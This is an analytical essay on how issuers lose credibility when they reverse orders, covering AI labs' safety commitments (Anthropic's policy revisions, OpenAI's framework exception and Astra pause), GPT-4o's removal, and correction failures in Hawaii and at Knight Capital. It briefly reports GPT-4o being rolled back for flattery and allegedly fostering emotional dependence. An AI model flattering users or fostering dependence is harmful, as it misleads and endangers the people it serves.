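A small calculation shows why reasons might matter. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that an issuer is principled, meaning it changes orders on their merits, and a 30% chance that it is an opportunist, meaning it changes them when that is convenient. Suppose also that opportunists reverse 40% of their orders whether or not there is evidence for a reversal, while principled issuers reverse 30% when there is evidence anyone can check and 5% when there is none.

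After a reversal backed by such evidence, the observer's belief that the issuer is principled is

(0.7 × 0.30) / (0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.40) = 0.21 / 0.33, or about 0.64.

After a reversal without evidence it is

(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40) = 0.035 / 0.155, or about 0.23.

So a reversal with evidence slightly lowers belief in the issuer, while one without evidence eliminates most of it. The table also includes a case in which the evidence is so strong that principled issuers reverse 90% of the time, and shows the belief in an issuer that keeps the order instead.

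| Evidence for changing course | Principled issuers reverse | Opportunists reverse | Belief after a reversal | Belief if the order stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40% | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Some, and anyone can check it | 30% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Very strong, and anyone can check it | 90% | 40% | 0.84 | 0.28 |

A reversal lowers the belief that an issuer is principled only when opportunists are more likely to make it than principled issuers are. When the evidence for reversing is very strong, the reversal raises that belief above its starting value of 0.70. This may have happened to Levy's president when he cited new information.

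The explanation stops working if nobody can check it. Suppose good evidence exists half the time, but anyone who reverses can claim to have it. Principled issuers then reverse 17.5% of the time overall, and after any reversal, observers' belief that the issuer is principled is about 0.51. This helps an opportunist with no evidence, for whom that belief would be 0.23 if claims could be checked, and hurts a principled issuer with good evidence, for whom it would be 0.64.

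Opportunists can also use real evidence to hide their motives. *Justifying Dissent* gives the example of a credible study suggesting that cutting police funding would increase violent crime. Once the study is public, even people who already opposed the cuts become more willing to say so, because others are less likely to infer racial intolerance from their position. If opportunistic labs likewise wait for a convenient test result and then reverse 80% of the time, belief falls from 0.64 to 0.47 in the lab example, even though the evidence is genuine.

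An explanation for a reversal protects the issuer's credibility to the extent that an opportunist would find it hard to give. Anyone can write "We have improved our safeguards." If a lab's head of safety says that the new filter stopped all 400 attack requests, her claim is more specific, but an opportunist could invent the number. The claim becomes hard to fake if she lets an outside tester replay the requests. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, he cited steps that Anthropic had taken, but the public could see neither the government's test results nor the full terms.

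The experiment by Evers and colleagues fits this argument poorly. Any president can say that a retreat is in America's interest, yet that justification still worked. The public seems to be more trusting than the observer in the calculation. A regulator with technical staff is probably less trusting than the public, though nobody has run the experiment on regulators.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

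On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which lets other software call a model. Many ChatGPT users complained, some because they had built their work around the old model and others because they had grown attached to it. The next day Sam Altman said that paying subscribers would be able to choose GPT-4o again, and within a week it was back in the model menu for all of them.

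Altman wrote that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake, and promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not bring the model back. The company said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. If that figure counted free users, who could not choose the model, it understated demand among the users who could.

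The August episode fits Snyder and Borghard's argument fairly well. The reversal gave angry users what they had asked for, so few had reason to complain that OpenAI was being inconsistent. Any damage to OpenAI's credibility came later, because users had learned that a removal might not be final if they protested, which made the next one harder to carry through. OpenAI had also promised plenty of notice without specifying a number of days, and whether fifteen days was plenty depended on what one used the model for. The vague wording protected OpenAI from a clear breach but gave subscribers little to plan around.

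OpenAI has not published figures that would show how much credibility it lost. It would help to know how many regular GPT-4o users cancelled after each removal compared with other subscribers, and whether those who stayed acted on later retirement dates or waited to see if the dates would change too.

### Staff, customers, regulators and rivals

The people in the surveys had only a few paragraphs to go on and nothing at stake. A lab's audiences usually know more and have something to lose, and they don't all want the same thing. To users who missed GPT-4o, its return was a correction. Lawsuits filed later in 2025 alleged that the model had encouraged emotional dependence and contributed to suicides. To someone with those worries, bringing it back could look like giving in to the attachment that was the problem. OpenAI had already rolled back an overly flattering update to the model in April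 2025.

Customers are the group most like voters, so the surveys are probably the best guide to them. But acting on distrust can be harder for a company than for a voter, because the company may have to rebuild its software to leave a lab. Many will therefore stay and protect themselves, for example by keeping a second supplier ready, which approval ratings would not measure.

Staff can often see the test results behind an order, so they are harder to fool and easier to convince. They also have to carry out the next order. If engineers have watched the head of safety lift three restrictions after a call from the sales department, they may question whether the fourth is serious before acting on it, even when minutes matter.

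Regulators can ask for evidence and remember the lab's previous answer. If they stop believing a lab, they may replace its voluntary promises with rules. Fearon's theory applies especially well to rivals, because each has to guess whether the others will stick to a commitment that costs them money. If a lab announces a pause and drops it after a week without giving a reason, a competitor that was also thinking of pausing has good reason not to.

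None of the experiments tested these audiences. The general mechanism should still apply, since all of them have to guess what an issuer will do next, but a 22-point fall in a president's approval can't be used to estimate how many customers a lab will lose.

### The cost of refusing to correct an error

Keeping a bad order can also reduce an issuer's credibility. In the calculation above, an issuer that ignores very strong evidence against its order drops from 0.70 to 0.28, almost as far as one that reverses with no evidence. When the evidence is weaker, keeping the order slightly improves the issuer's credibility. A lab that wants to look principled therefore has some reason to keep the order until the evidence is overwhelming, even if doing so causes harm in the meantime.

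John and colleagues (2019), in *Self presentational consequences*, propose that people think less of someone who refuses to back down despite contrary evidence. They describe a start-up whose founders named it Bodega, although numerous investors and advisers had told them the name was culturally insensitive. A backlash then forced the founders to change it to Stockwell. One of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, has had other papers retracted, so the claim needs support from other sources.

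Some other evidence points the opposite way. In Dorison, Umphres and Lerner's study, observers entrusted more money to people who had stuck with a failing course. The Levy experiment can't settle the question because none of its six presidents used force after receiving information against it. Trager and Vavreck come closer by comparing a president who backs down with one who fights a losing war. That comparison fits a lab better, because a lab must often choose between an embarrassing reversal now and a worse one after the harm has become obvious.

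### What lowers the cost

| Measure | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Say what new information prompted the change | Approval of 65% instead of 29% in the experiment by Levy and colleagues; Levendusky and Horowitz also found that new information helps | Good for the general public, untested for labs |
| Have independent experts support the change | A smaller follow-up survey by Levy and colleagues | Fair |
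| Say how the change serves the audience | Worked for both Trump and Obama in the experiment by Evers and colleagues | Fair, but probably weaker with experts |
| Admit uncertainty in the first announcement | Kreps and Kriner's experiments on epidemic forecasts | Fair, from one setting |
| Let outsiders check the evidence | The calculation above | Reasoning only |
| State in the original order what would end it | A suggestion by Levy and colleagues that people read "at this time" into a promise to stay out | Conjecture |
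| Keep the original order vague | Crises studied by Snyder and Borghard | Fair, but it weakens the order |

Vague wording is the easiest of these to use and the worst for a safety order. If the head of safety had written on Friday that the lab "may limit some features as appropriate", nobody could have accused her of inconsistency on Monday, but the reseller might not have limited anything.

A lab can keep an order firm and still leave itself a way out by stating what would end the order. Suppose Friday's order had said that the restriction would last until a new filter blocked every attack request on file. Lifting the restriction on Monday, once the filter had passed, would then have followed the order rather than contradicted it, and the reseller would have no reason to take the next order less seriously. The wording also commits the lab to lifting the restriction if the filter passes.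 If the head of safety keeps it anyway, she will have to explain the inconsistency.

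## Changing a published safety commitment

Friday's restriction was a single order that covered one weekend. Suppose the invented lab has also published a standing promise to pause a model's training if the model fails a test for dangerous hacking ability, and to resume only once the lab has better safeguards. Customers, regulators and competitors act on that promise long before any model fails. If the lab can rewrite the promise as soon as a model fails the test, they have little to rely on.

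### Why a lab will want to break a promise it was right to make

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once people have built houses, defending them is cheaper than letting them flood, so the government will pay. People foresee this and build. The announced policy was best when the government chose it but not when the time came to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected had happened. Economists call this time inconsistency.

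Suppose a regulator accepts the lab's promise in place of a strict rule, which saves the lab 30 units. The model has a one-in-five chance of failing the test. If it does, pausing would lose the lab 50 units of business and spare it 20 units of expected harm, a net loss of 30. The average loss from the promise is therefore 6 units (a fifth of 30), so the promise is worth making, with an average gain of 24.

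When a model fails, the lab already has its 30 units and faces only the loss from pausing. If breaking the promise means losing 10 units in credibility, the lab will break it. A regulator who can do the same arithmetic will impose the strict rule from the start, so the lab never gets the 24 units.

The lab can escape this only by making sure it would lose heavily by breaking its word. Public embarrassment of the kind measured in the experiments on presidents' threats could do this if it brought the lab's loss from breaking the promise to 35 units. The lab would then pause, and the regulator could believe its promise. A law, or a contract with a penalty, could do the same.

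### Escape clauses

An escape clause states in advance when someone may depart from a promise. In *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1995), Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland interpret the gold standard as a promise with such a clause. Governments promised to exchange their currency for gold at a fixed price, but they could suspend the exchange during a war if they returned to the old price afterwards. Britain suspended it in 1797, while fighting France, and resumed it in 1821. The clause worked because anyone could see whether there was a war, and no government would start one just to avoid paying out gold.

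Suppose that in one out of every four failed tests, a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model, so pausing would prevent no harm and the lab would lose the full 50 units. The table shows what the lab does under three versions of its promise. It assumes the lab loses 35 units if it openly breaks the promise, but only 10 if it uses a vague exception, because nobody can tell a good reason from an excuse.

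| Promise | Ordinary failure (pausing costs 30) | Competitor has already released a similar model (pausing costs 50) |
|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | Pauses | Breaks the promise and loses 35 |
| An exception that outsiders can check | Pauses | Carries on and loses nothing |
| "We may adjust this if competition requires" | Carries on and loses 10 | Carries on and loses 10 |

The checkable exception only saves the lab's credibility. It doesn't reduce the number of pauses, because the lab was going to break an absolute promise in the fourth case anyway. The vague exception eliminates every pause. A useful exception therefore depends on something that outsiders can observe and the lab doesn't control.

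### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The promise was close to absolute, but a footnote allowed an exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

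Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 24 February 2026, replaced the pledge with two narrower promises to delay. First, Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. This delay will last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument about its own, Anthropic will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

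If Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, neither promise applies. A pause would set Anthropic back most in that situation, so it has kept the promise where it is easy to keep and dropped it where breaking it would be tempting. "Highly capable" also refers to a model's ability to automate research, and for now the test is AI research. For a model that could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic promises particular safeguards but no delay.

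Anthropic's main reason is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If others carried on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In Homer, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards them. The ropes help only because he will later want to be free of them, though the board member could answer that Odysseus, unlike an AI company, had no competitors.

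The argument is strongest where a pause would prevent no harm. But a pause can still prevent harm when a competitor is careless, because two dangerous models can do more damage than one, particularly if the careful company has more customers. Anthropic already had a footnote for this case, and could have kept the pledge and made the footnote more precise, for example by saying what evidence about a competitor would count. But if Anthropic knew that it would not keep the pledge in a close race, leaving it in place would have misled anyone who relied on it, and it was better to admit this in February than during a race.

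The change also affects people who never dealt with Anthropic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. A legislator who wants to require a pause can still cite OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model that reaches its highest danger level, but can no longer cite Anthropic's earlier pledge.

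Four more revisions had followed by July. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, which allows a pause but does not require one. Version 3.0 had introduced regular public assessments called Risk Reports, and version 3.2 let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of them and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

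Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, kept both promises to delay but changed when they apply. A model now counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic explained that a steady overall pace would not meet the second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic also now guarantees unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than sharing them with all regular-clearance staff.

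Some of Anthropic's newer commitments are not in the policy. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls such measures first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Until then, Anthropic could drop the 14-day wait without the board approval and changelog entry that a policy change requires.

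In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei had not explained why he expects Anthropic to notice the problem and then stop. The objection is fair, because by then the company would have the most to lose from stopping.

### OpenAI's exception for careless competitors

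OpenAI kept its promise but wrote an exception into it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), models with "High" capability need strong safeguards before release, and models with "Critical" capability need them during development as well. When it published the framework, OpenAI explained that it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions:

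- It would rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's exception and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced AI. The four conditions are more specific than Anthropic's "significant lead", but outsiders can confidently check only the public acknowledgement. OpenAI itself decides whether a competitor's system is high-risk, which safeguards are comparable and how much extra risk is meaningful.

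Google DeepMind's clause is looser still. The company wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones, but it set no test for deciding when too few had.

| | Anthropic before February 2026 | Anthropic since then | OpenAI since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it promises | No dangerous model without adequate safeguards | To delay a highly capable model when clearly ahead, or when all its competitors are careful | Safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one |
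| What releases it | Another developer passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | It no longer believes it has a significant lead, or a competitor is careless | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| What it must then do | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation | Publish its comparison with competitors if it relies on one, with board and trust approval if that comparison is a major reason | Meet the four conditions |

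OpenAI has not cited its exception in its published accounts of Astra, the model to which it applied the framework in August 2026. Astra fell under a different rule, which requires OpenAI to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow development, as the framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that some training and testing of Astra met the company's new security requirements, while many other workloads remained paused.

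OpenAI slowed down rather than halting, but it had a reasonable defence. In August it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. That last condition is the weakness, because in April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what a Critical standard would require. It left the test blank and filled it in sixteen months later, when a valuable model depended on the result. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated Astra Critical, described the safeguards such a model needs and judged that Astra had them. OpenAI evidently lost something through the delays, so the promise had some force. Outsiders still can't tell whether the standard was strict or was just what OpenAI could meet by September.

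OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework because it needed an approach that went beyond the current one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. Three months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company now contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and protects against misuse after release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by then. In November, readers looking for OpenAI's commitments therefore had an old text that the company considered insufficient and several posts about its current practices, which it can change.

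### The legal duty to publish and justify a change

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, made some of these documents legally binding. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows SB 53 closely. In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

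| | What a company must do after a change | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish the modified framework and a justification, if the change is material | 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same | 30 days | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU code of practice | Give the EU's AI Office the updated framework, with a changelog explaining how and why it changed | 5 business days after confirming the update | None under the code, but up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

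A company that breaks its framework in California can therefore be fined, but one that first amends the framework and explains the change within thirty days has complied. The law makes it harder to quietly ignore a promise but does little to stop a company from withdrawing one. The public also gets no advance notice, because the thirty days begin with the change. California's fines are small for these companies. Scripps News puts Anthropic's market value at around $1.3 trillion, so a $1 million penalty would matter mainly for the publicity. A European fine could matter more, since the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million.

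It can also be unclear which document the law covers. OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. Mowshowitz complains that this shows Anthropic will write one document for the law and another "for real".

If the invented lab does the same, it could remove the promise to pause from its safety policy, leave its legal framework unchanged and argue that it doesn't have to justify the change to anyone. California's attorney general could answer that SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough that a safety policy might count as part of one, whatever its title. The attorney general could also answer that the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and that such a statement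 could appear in any document. Until a court decides, a reader should compare both documents whenever either one changes.

### A checklist for judging a change

The questions below apply to any change in a published commitment. The last column answers them for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

| Question | A good answer | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much notice did people get? | Enough to object or make other plans before the change takes effect | None required: Anthropic's rules allow it to publish on the day a change takes effect, and it announced this one that day |
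| Can a reader see what changed? | A marked-up copy, or a list matching each old promise to its replacement | Only in part: the changelog calls it a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a summary |
| What are the reasons? | New facts or a named mistake, specific enough to dispute | A clear argument about competitors, resting on a forecast |
| Who approved it? | Someone who doesn't gain from the change, with any dissent on record | The rules require board approval in consultation with the trust, but the changelog doesn't record the trust's advice |
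| Was the old rule about to apply? | No, or the old rule still covers the case at hand | Possibly |

Anthropic documents smaller changes better. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) links to marked-up copies of versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not of 3.0. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a marked-up copy would be hard to read. A list of old promises and their replacements would have been more useful.

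Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps each former safety goal with its original text and target date. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of outside participants in Anthropic's reward programme, with a focus on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic marked it complete in October, after a comparison with attacks on its biological weapons classifiers. Because the original text is still there, readers can see that the goal also covered chemical weapons and ask what happened to that part.

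The timing of a change is the hardest thing for outsiders to judge. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The old policy required Anthropic, once a model crossed that threshold, to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. The new policy dropped this requirement when it was close to applying. But Anthropic had already published a report on much the same risk for its newest model, so it doesn't seem to have changed the policy to avoid that work.

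In an earlier and clearer case, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. It had published a marked-up copy and explained that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a jailbroken model rather than from a few employees stealing one. That explanation may well be right. People often discover that a rule is badly drafted only when they are about to apply it, so suspicious timing justifies examining the explanation closely but doesn't prove bad faith.

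Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, two weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under the old threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, a model qualified if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team of experts cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new one, a model qualifies if it could substitute for one of a few hundred leading specialists in making a weapon that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new wording requires more ability from the model but less potential damage, so the text alone doesn't show whether Anthropic relaxed the rule. Anthropic could settle this by reporting its next model's results against both wordings.

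A lab can also remove the suspicion in advance. Members of the US Congress set their own pay, but under the Twenty-seventh Amendment a change takes effect only after the next House election. The invented lab could similarly provide that any weakening of its promises takes effect 90 days after publication and never applies to a model already in training. If a model then failed the hacking test, the lab could rewrite its promise for later models but would still have to pause as promised. It would sometimes have to follow a rule it had come to think mistaken, and in the example it would lose 30 units by doing so. In return, the regulator would have a reason to believe the promise when the lab made it.

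## Making a reversal reach everyone and take effect

When the hypothetical lab's head of safety lifts Friday's restriction on Monday at ten, her announcement doesn't restore access by itself. An engineer has to edit the access settings again, and the cloud company that resells the model has to do the same on its own machines. If the message to the reseller goes to someone on holiday, its customers stay locked out. It is worse if the reseller misses a new restriction, because it will keep offering the coding tools to everyone.

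Officials have investigated two such failures in detail: a false missile alert in Hawaii and a software fault at a stockbroker.

### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

At 8.05 on a Saturday morning, a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency began an unannounced missile drill during a shift change. The supervisor phoned the warning centre, pretended to be the US Pacific Command and played a recording. It began and ended with "EXERCISE, EXERCISE, EXERCISE" but also included "THIS IS NOT A DRILL", according to the *Preliminary Report* (2018) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasters and phone networks. The officer at the alert computer later said he had taken it for a real attack. He chose the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. At 8.07 people across the state received a warning on their phones to take shelter from an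 incoming missile.

The agency knew of the mistake almost at once. According to the log in the state's own inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), an officer told the counties over a dedicated line at 8.09 that there was no threat, then held a roll call to make sure each had heard. By 8.13 staff had cancelled the alert. This kept it from reaching phones that had been off or out of range, but sent nothing to people who had already read it. They received a correction on their phones 38 minutes after the alert, at 8.45.

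| Period | Minutes | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|
| 8.07 to 8.26 | 19 | Confirmed the mistake, cancelled the alert, answered calls, posted on social media |
| 8.26 to 8.31 | 5 | Sought advice from FEMA, the federal emergency agency, and settled on a type of message |
| 8.31 to 8.45 | 14 | Logged in, wrote the correction and sent it |

Most of the delay came from the agency having no correction ready. "We didn't have a message scripted that said this is a false alarm," Governor David Ige said, according to Civil Beat's *False Missile Threat Mistakenly Triggered As Part Of Internal Drill* (2018). Staff had practised the missile checklist 26 times, but it had no step for telling the public that an alert was false. The agency's planners had already noticed that it needed an all-clear message. If the menu had included one, staff could probably have sent the correction when they cancelled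 the alert, about six minutes after the mistake.

Sources disagree about whether staff also thought they needed permission. In its statement that day, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) wrote that it sent the correction "after getting authorization" from FEMA's alert system. Oliveira found that the agency mistakenly believed it had to consult FEMA. But DHS OIG's *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018) reports that staff later told inspectors they had known they could act alone and had wanted advice because the original alert was so serious. By then, FEMA had asked an agency official to remove similar wording about authorization from an earlier account, so the same-day statement is probably better evidence of what people believed that morning. Consulting FEMA took only about five minutes, but doubts about permission may also have kept staff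 from starting sooner.

Meanwhile, the news reached the public unevenly. An employee posted it on a personal Facebook page at 8.13, a television station sent it to users of its app at 8.19, and the agency tweeted it at 8.20. People who phoned the agency might not get through because its lines were congested. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, her Senate testimony for the FCC, Nicole McGinnis (2018) recommended that agencies send corrections over the same systems as the false alert. The people who received the alert need the correction, and many of them don't follow the agency on Twitter.

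The correction also shouldn't depend on the person who made the mistake. When a colleague told the officer who had sent the alert to cancel it, he didn't respond, and someone else took over his mouse.

Some agencies used alert software that could not cancel a message. The city of Monterey Park, California, once sent a live alert instead of a test and had no way to cancel it. FEMA had recommended in 2015 that suppliers add a cancel function, but did not require it. A lab should check that any system it uses to send orders can also withdraw them, and should write the withdrawal message before it needs one.

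### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Going back to an earlier version can also make a fault worse. Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US stock trading, had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August 2012. The fullest account is the US stock market regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), in which Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying most of the findings.

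The code ran on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market. Those servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg and to be triggered by the same flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. Flagged orders would start the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

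Power Peg filled a large order by sending out many small ones, and it used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting Power Peg. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending small orders and didn't stop.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers and flagged orders were still arriving, so the fault spread to them as well.

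| | Flagged orders on servers 1 to 7 | Flagged orders on server 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before staff removed the new code | Handled correctly | Power Peg, without a working counter |
| Afterwards | Power Peg, without a working counter | Power Peg, without a working counter |

Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The SEC did not work out how much of the loss came from removing the new code.

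Power Peg had been harmless for years only because no order had switched it on. Knight restored the old software but kept sending it the new orders, which carried the flag that activated Power Peg. To undo the change safely, staff needed to stop those orders first or disconnect the system from the market, and they had no guidance on when to disconnect. Before a lab brings back an old model, it should list everything that has changed since that model last worked, including the instructions and tools that other software now sends it.

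Knight also missed a warning. From about 8.01 that morning, with the market due to open at 9.30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the order system and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because one of its trading desks was still using test data on the Monday morning after a weekend disaster test. The company then added a check of the test data to its disaster checklist, but didn't broadly review its protection against wrong orders.

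### What to send, and what to ask for in return

On Monday the invented lab's head of safety could send this message to her engineers and the reseller:

> This is version 2 of Directive 41, issued by the head of safety on Monday at 10.00. It replaces version 1. Unvetted customers may use the coding tools again, with the new filter on. The old limit of one hour a day does not return. Reply now with the version number and the settings you will change. Reply again when you have changed them.

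The engineer can tell from the number which order she means if several are in force, and from the version which text is the latest. She also says what the message replaces and that the old cap stays off, so the engineer doesn't have to guess which earlier state to restore.

Recipients also need to know that she sent it, since someone who wants attack code has a good reason to forge an order lifting the restriction. A familiar name on an e-mail proves little, but a digital signature lets the recipient check that the message came from the holder of a particular secret key and that nobody has altered it. Last month's order still has a valid signature, however, so recipients also need to check the version.

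Asking the engineer which settings will change is a form of read-back. Pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instructions so the controller can catch a mistake. Oliveira recommended that Hawaii's staff repeat directives aloud, and that the confirmation box name the action, such as sending a real missile alert. In January the officer was asked only whether he wanted to send "this Alert", wording that couldn't help someone who had picked the wrong one.

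Every recipient should acknowledge the order, and a named person should call anyone who doesn't. The lab needs a list of recipients for this, which it should draw up before an emergency. Hawaii's roll call was a good way to reach the counties, but an agency official called two of them again about fifteen minutes later, perhaps not knowing that they had already answered. If the lab enters the replies in its log of directives, everybody can see who hasn't replied.

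An acknowledgement shows only what someone believes they have done, and Knight's technician presumably believed that all eight servers had the new code. The lab should therefore test what the model does. Staff can use an ordinary unvetted account to send a harmless coding request, which should succeed, and an attack request, which the filter should block.

A few such requests may miss a faulty server. If one of eight servers is faulty and each request goes to a server at random, the chance that *n* requests all miss it is (7/8)^*n*. Ten requests would all miss it 26% of the time, and it takes 23 to bring the chance below 5%. If one of 200 servers is faulty, it takes about 600. Testing each server by name is more reliable and needs only eight requests in the first case and 200 in the second.

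### Messages that arrive late or in the wrong order

Suppose that at 10.30 on Monday the head of safety finds a gap in the filter and issues version 3, which restores the restriction. The reseller's mail system then delivers version 2 after version 3.

| Arrives at the reseller | Message | If the reseller obeys each message as it arrives | If the reseller ignores any version lower than its latest |
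|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 8.50 pm | Version 1: restrict | Restricted | Restricted |
| Monday, 10.31 am | Version 3: restrict | Restricted | Restricted |
| Monday, 10.45 am | Version 2: lift | Open to everyone | Restricted |

All three messages are genuine, and the reseller obeys each one. But without version numbers, it still ends up offering the coding tools when the lab has forbidden this.

Version numbers work only if one office assigns them. If the head of safety and the on-call engineer each send a version 3, the reseller can't tell which to follow. The reseller's software also has to store the highest number it has received, even through a restart. Each version should state the whole rule rather than a change to the previous one. A reseller that missed Saturday's exception for universities would still get it from Sunday's text.

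During the January 2025 wildfires, Los Angeles County accidentally sent evacuation warnings to nearly 10 million people, according to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (2025). In the following days, some phones kept receiving alerts even after the county had confirmed, through its own software and outside tracking systems, that none were active (LA County, 2025). In an e-mail obtained by ABC News, someone asking for help wrote that no alerts were active but all efforts to control the error had failed. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that these "echo alerts" continued as mobile phone towers came back online after losing power.

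Version numbers can't help a recipient that has an old message but never received the newer one. In that case, an expiry date on the old message can reduce the harm it does.

### Why web certificates now expire sooner

Web engineers have worked on this problem for decades. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a file in which a trusted company vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to the bank. Anyone who steals the matching secret key can impersonate the bank until the certificate expires. The company, known as a certificate authority, can revoke the certificate early, but it then has to let browsers know.

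Certificate authorities at first published lists of revoked certificates. As the lists grew, browsers began asking the authority about one certificate at a time. But the authority doesn't always answer. If browsers refused to open a site without an answer, a fault at one authority would block every site it had certified, and people couldn't log in to hotel wifi, because the browser can't reach the authority until they have logged in. Most browsers therefore accepted the certificate without a warning if they got no answer.

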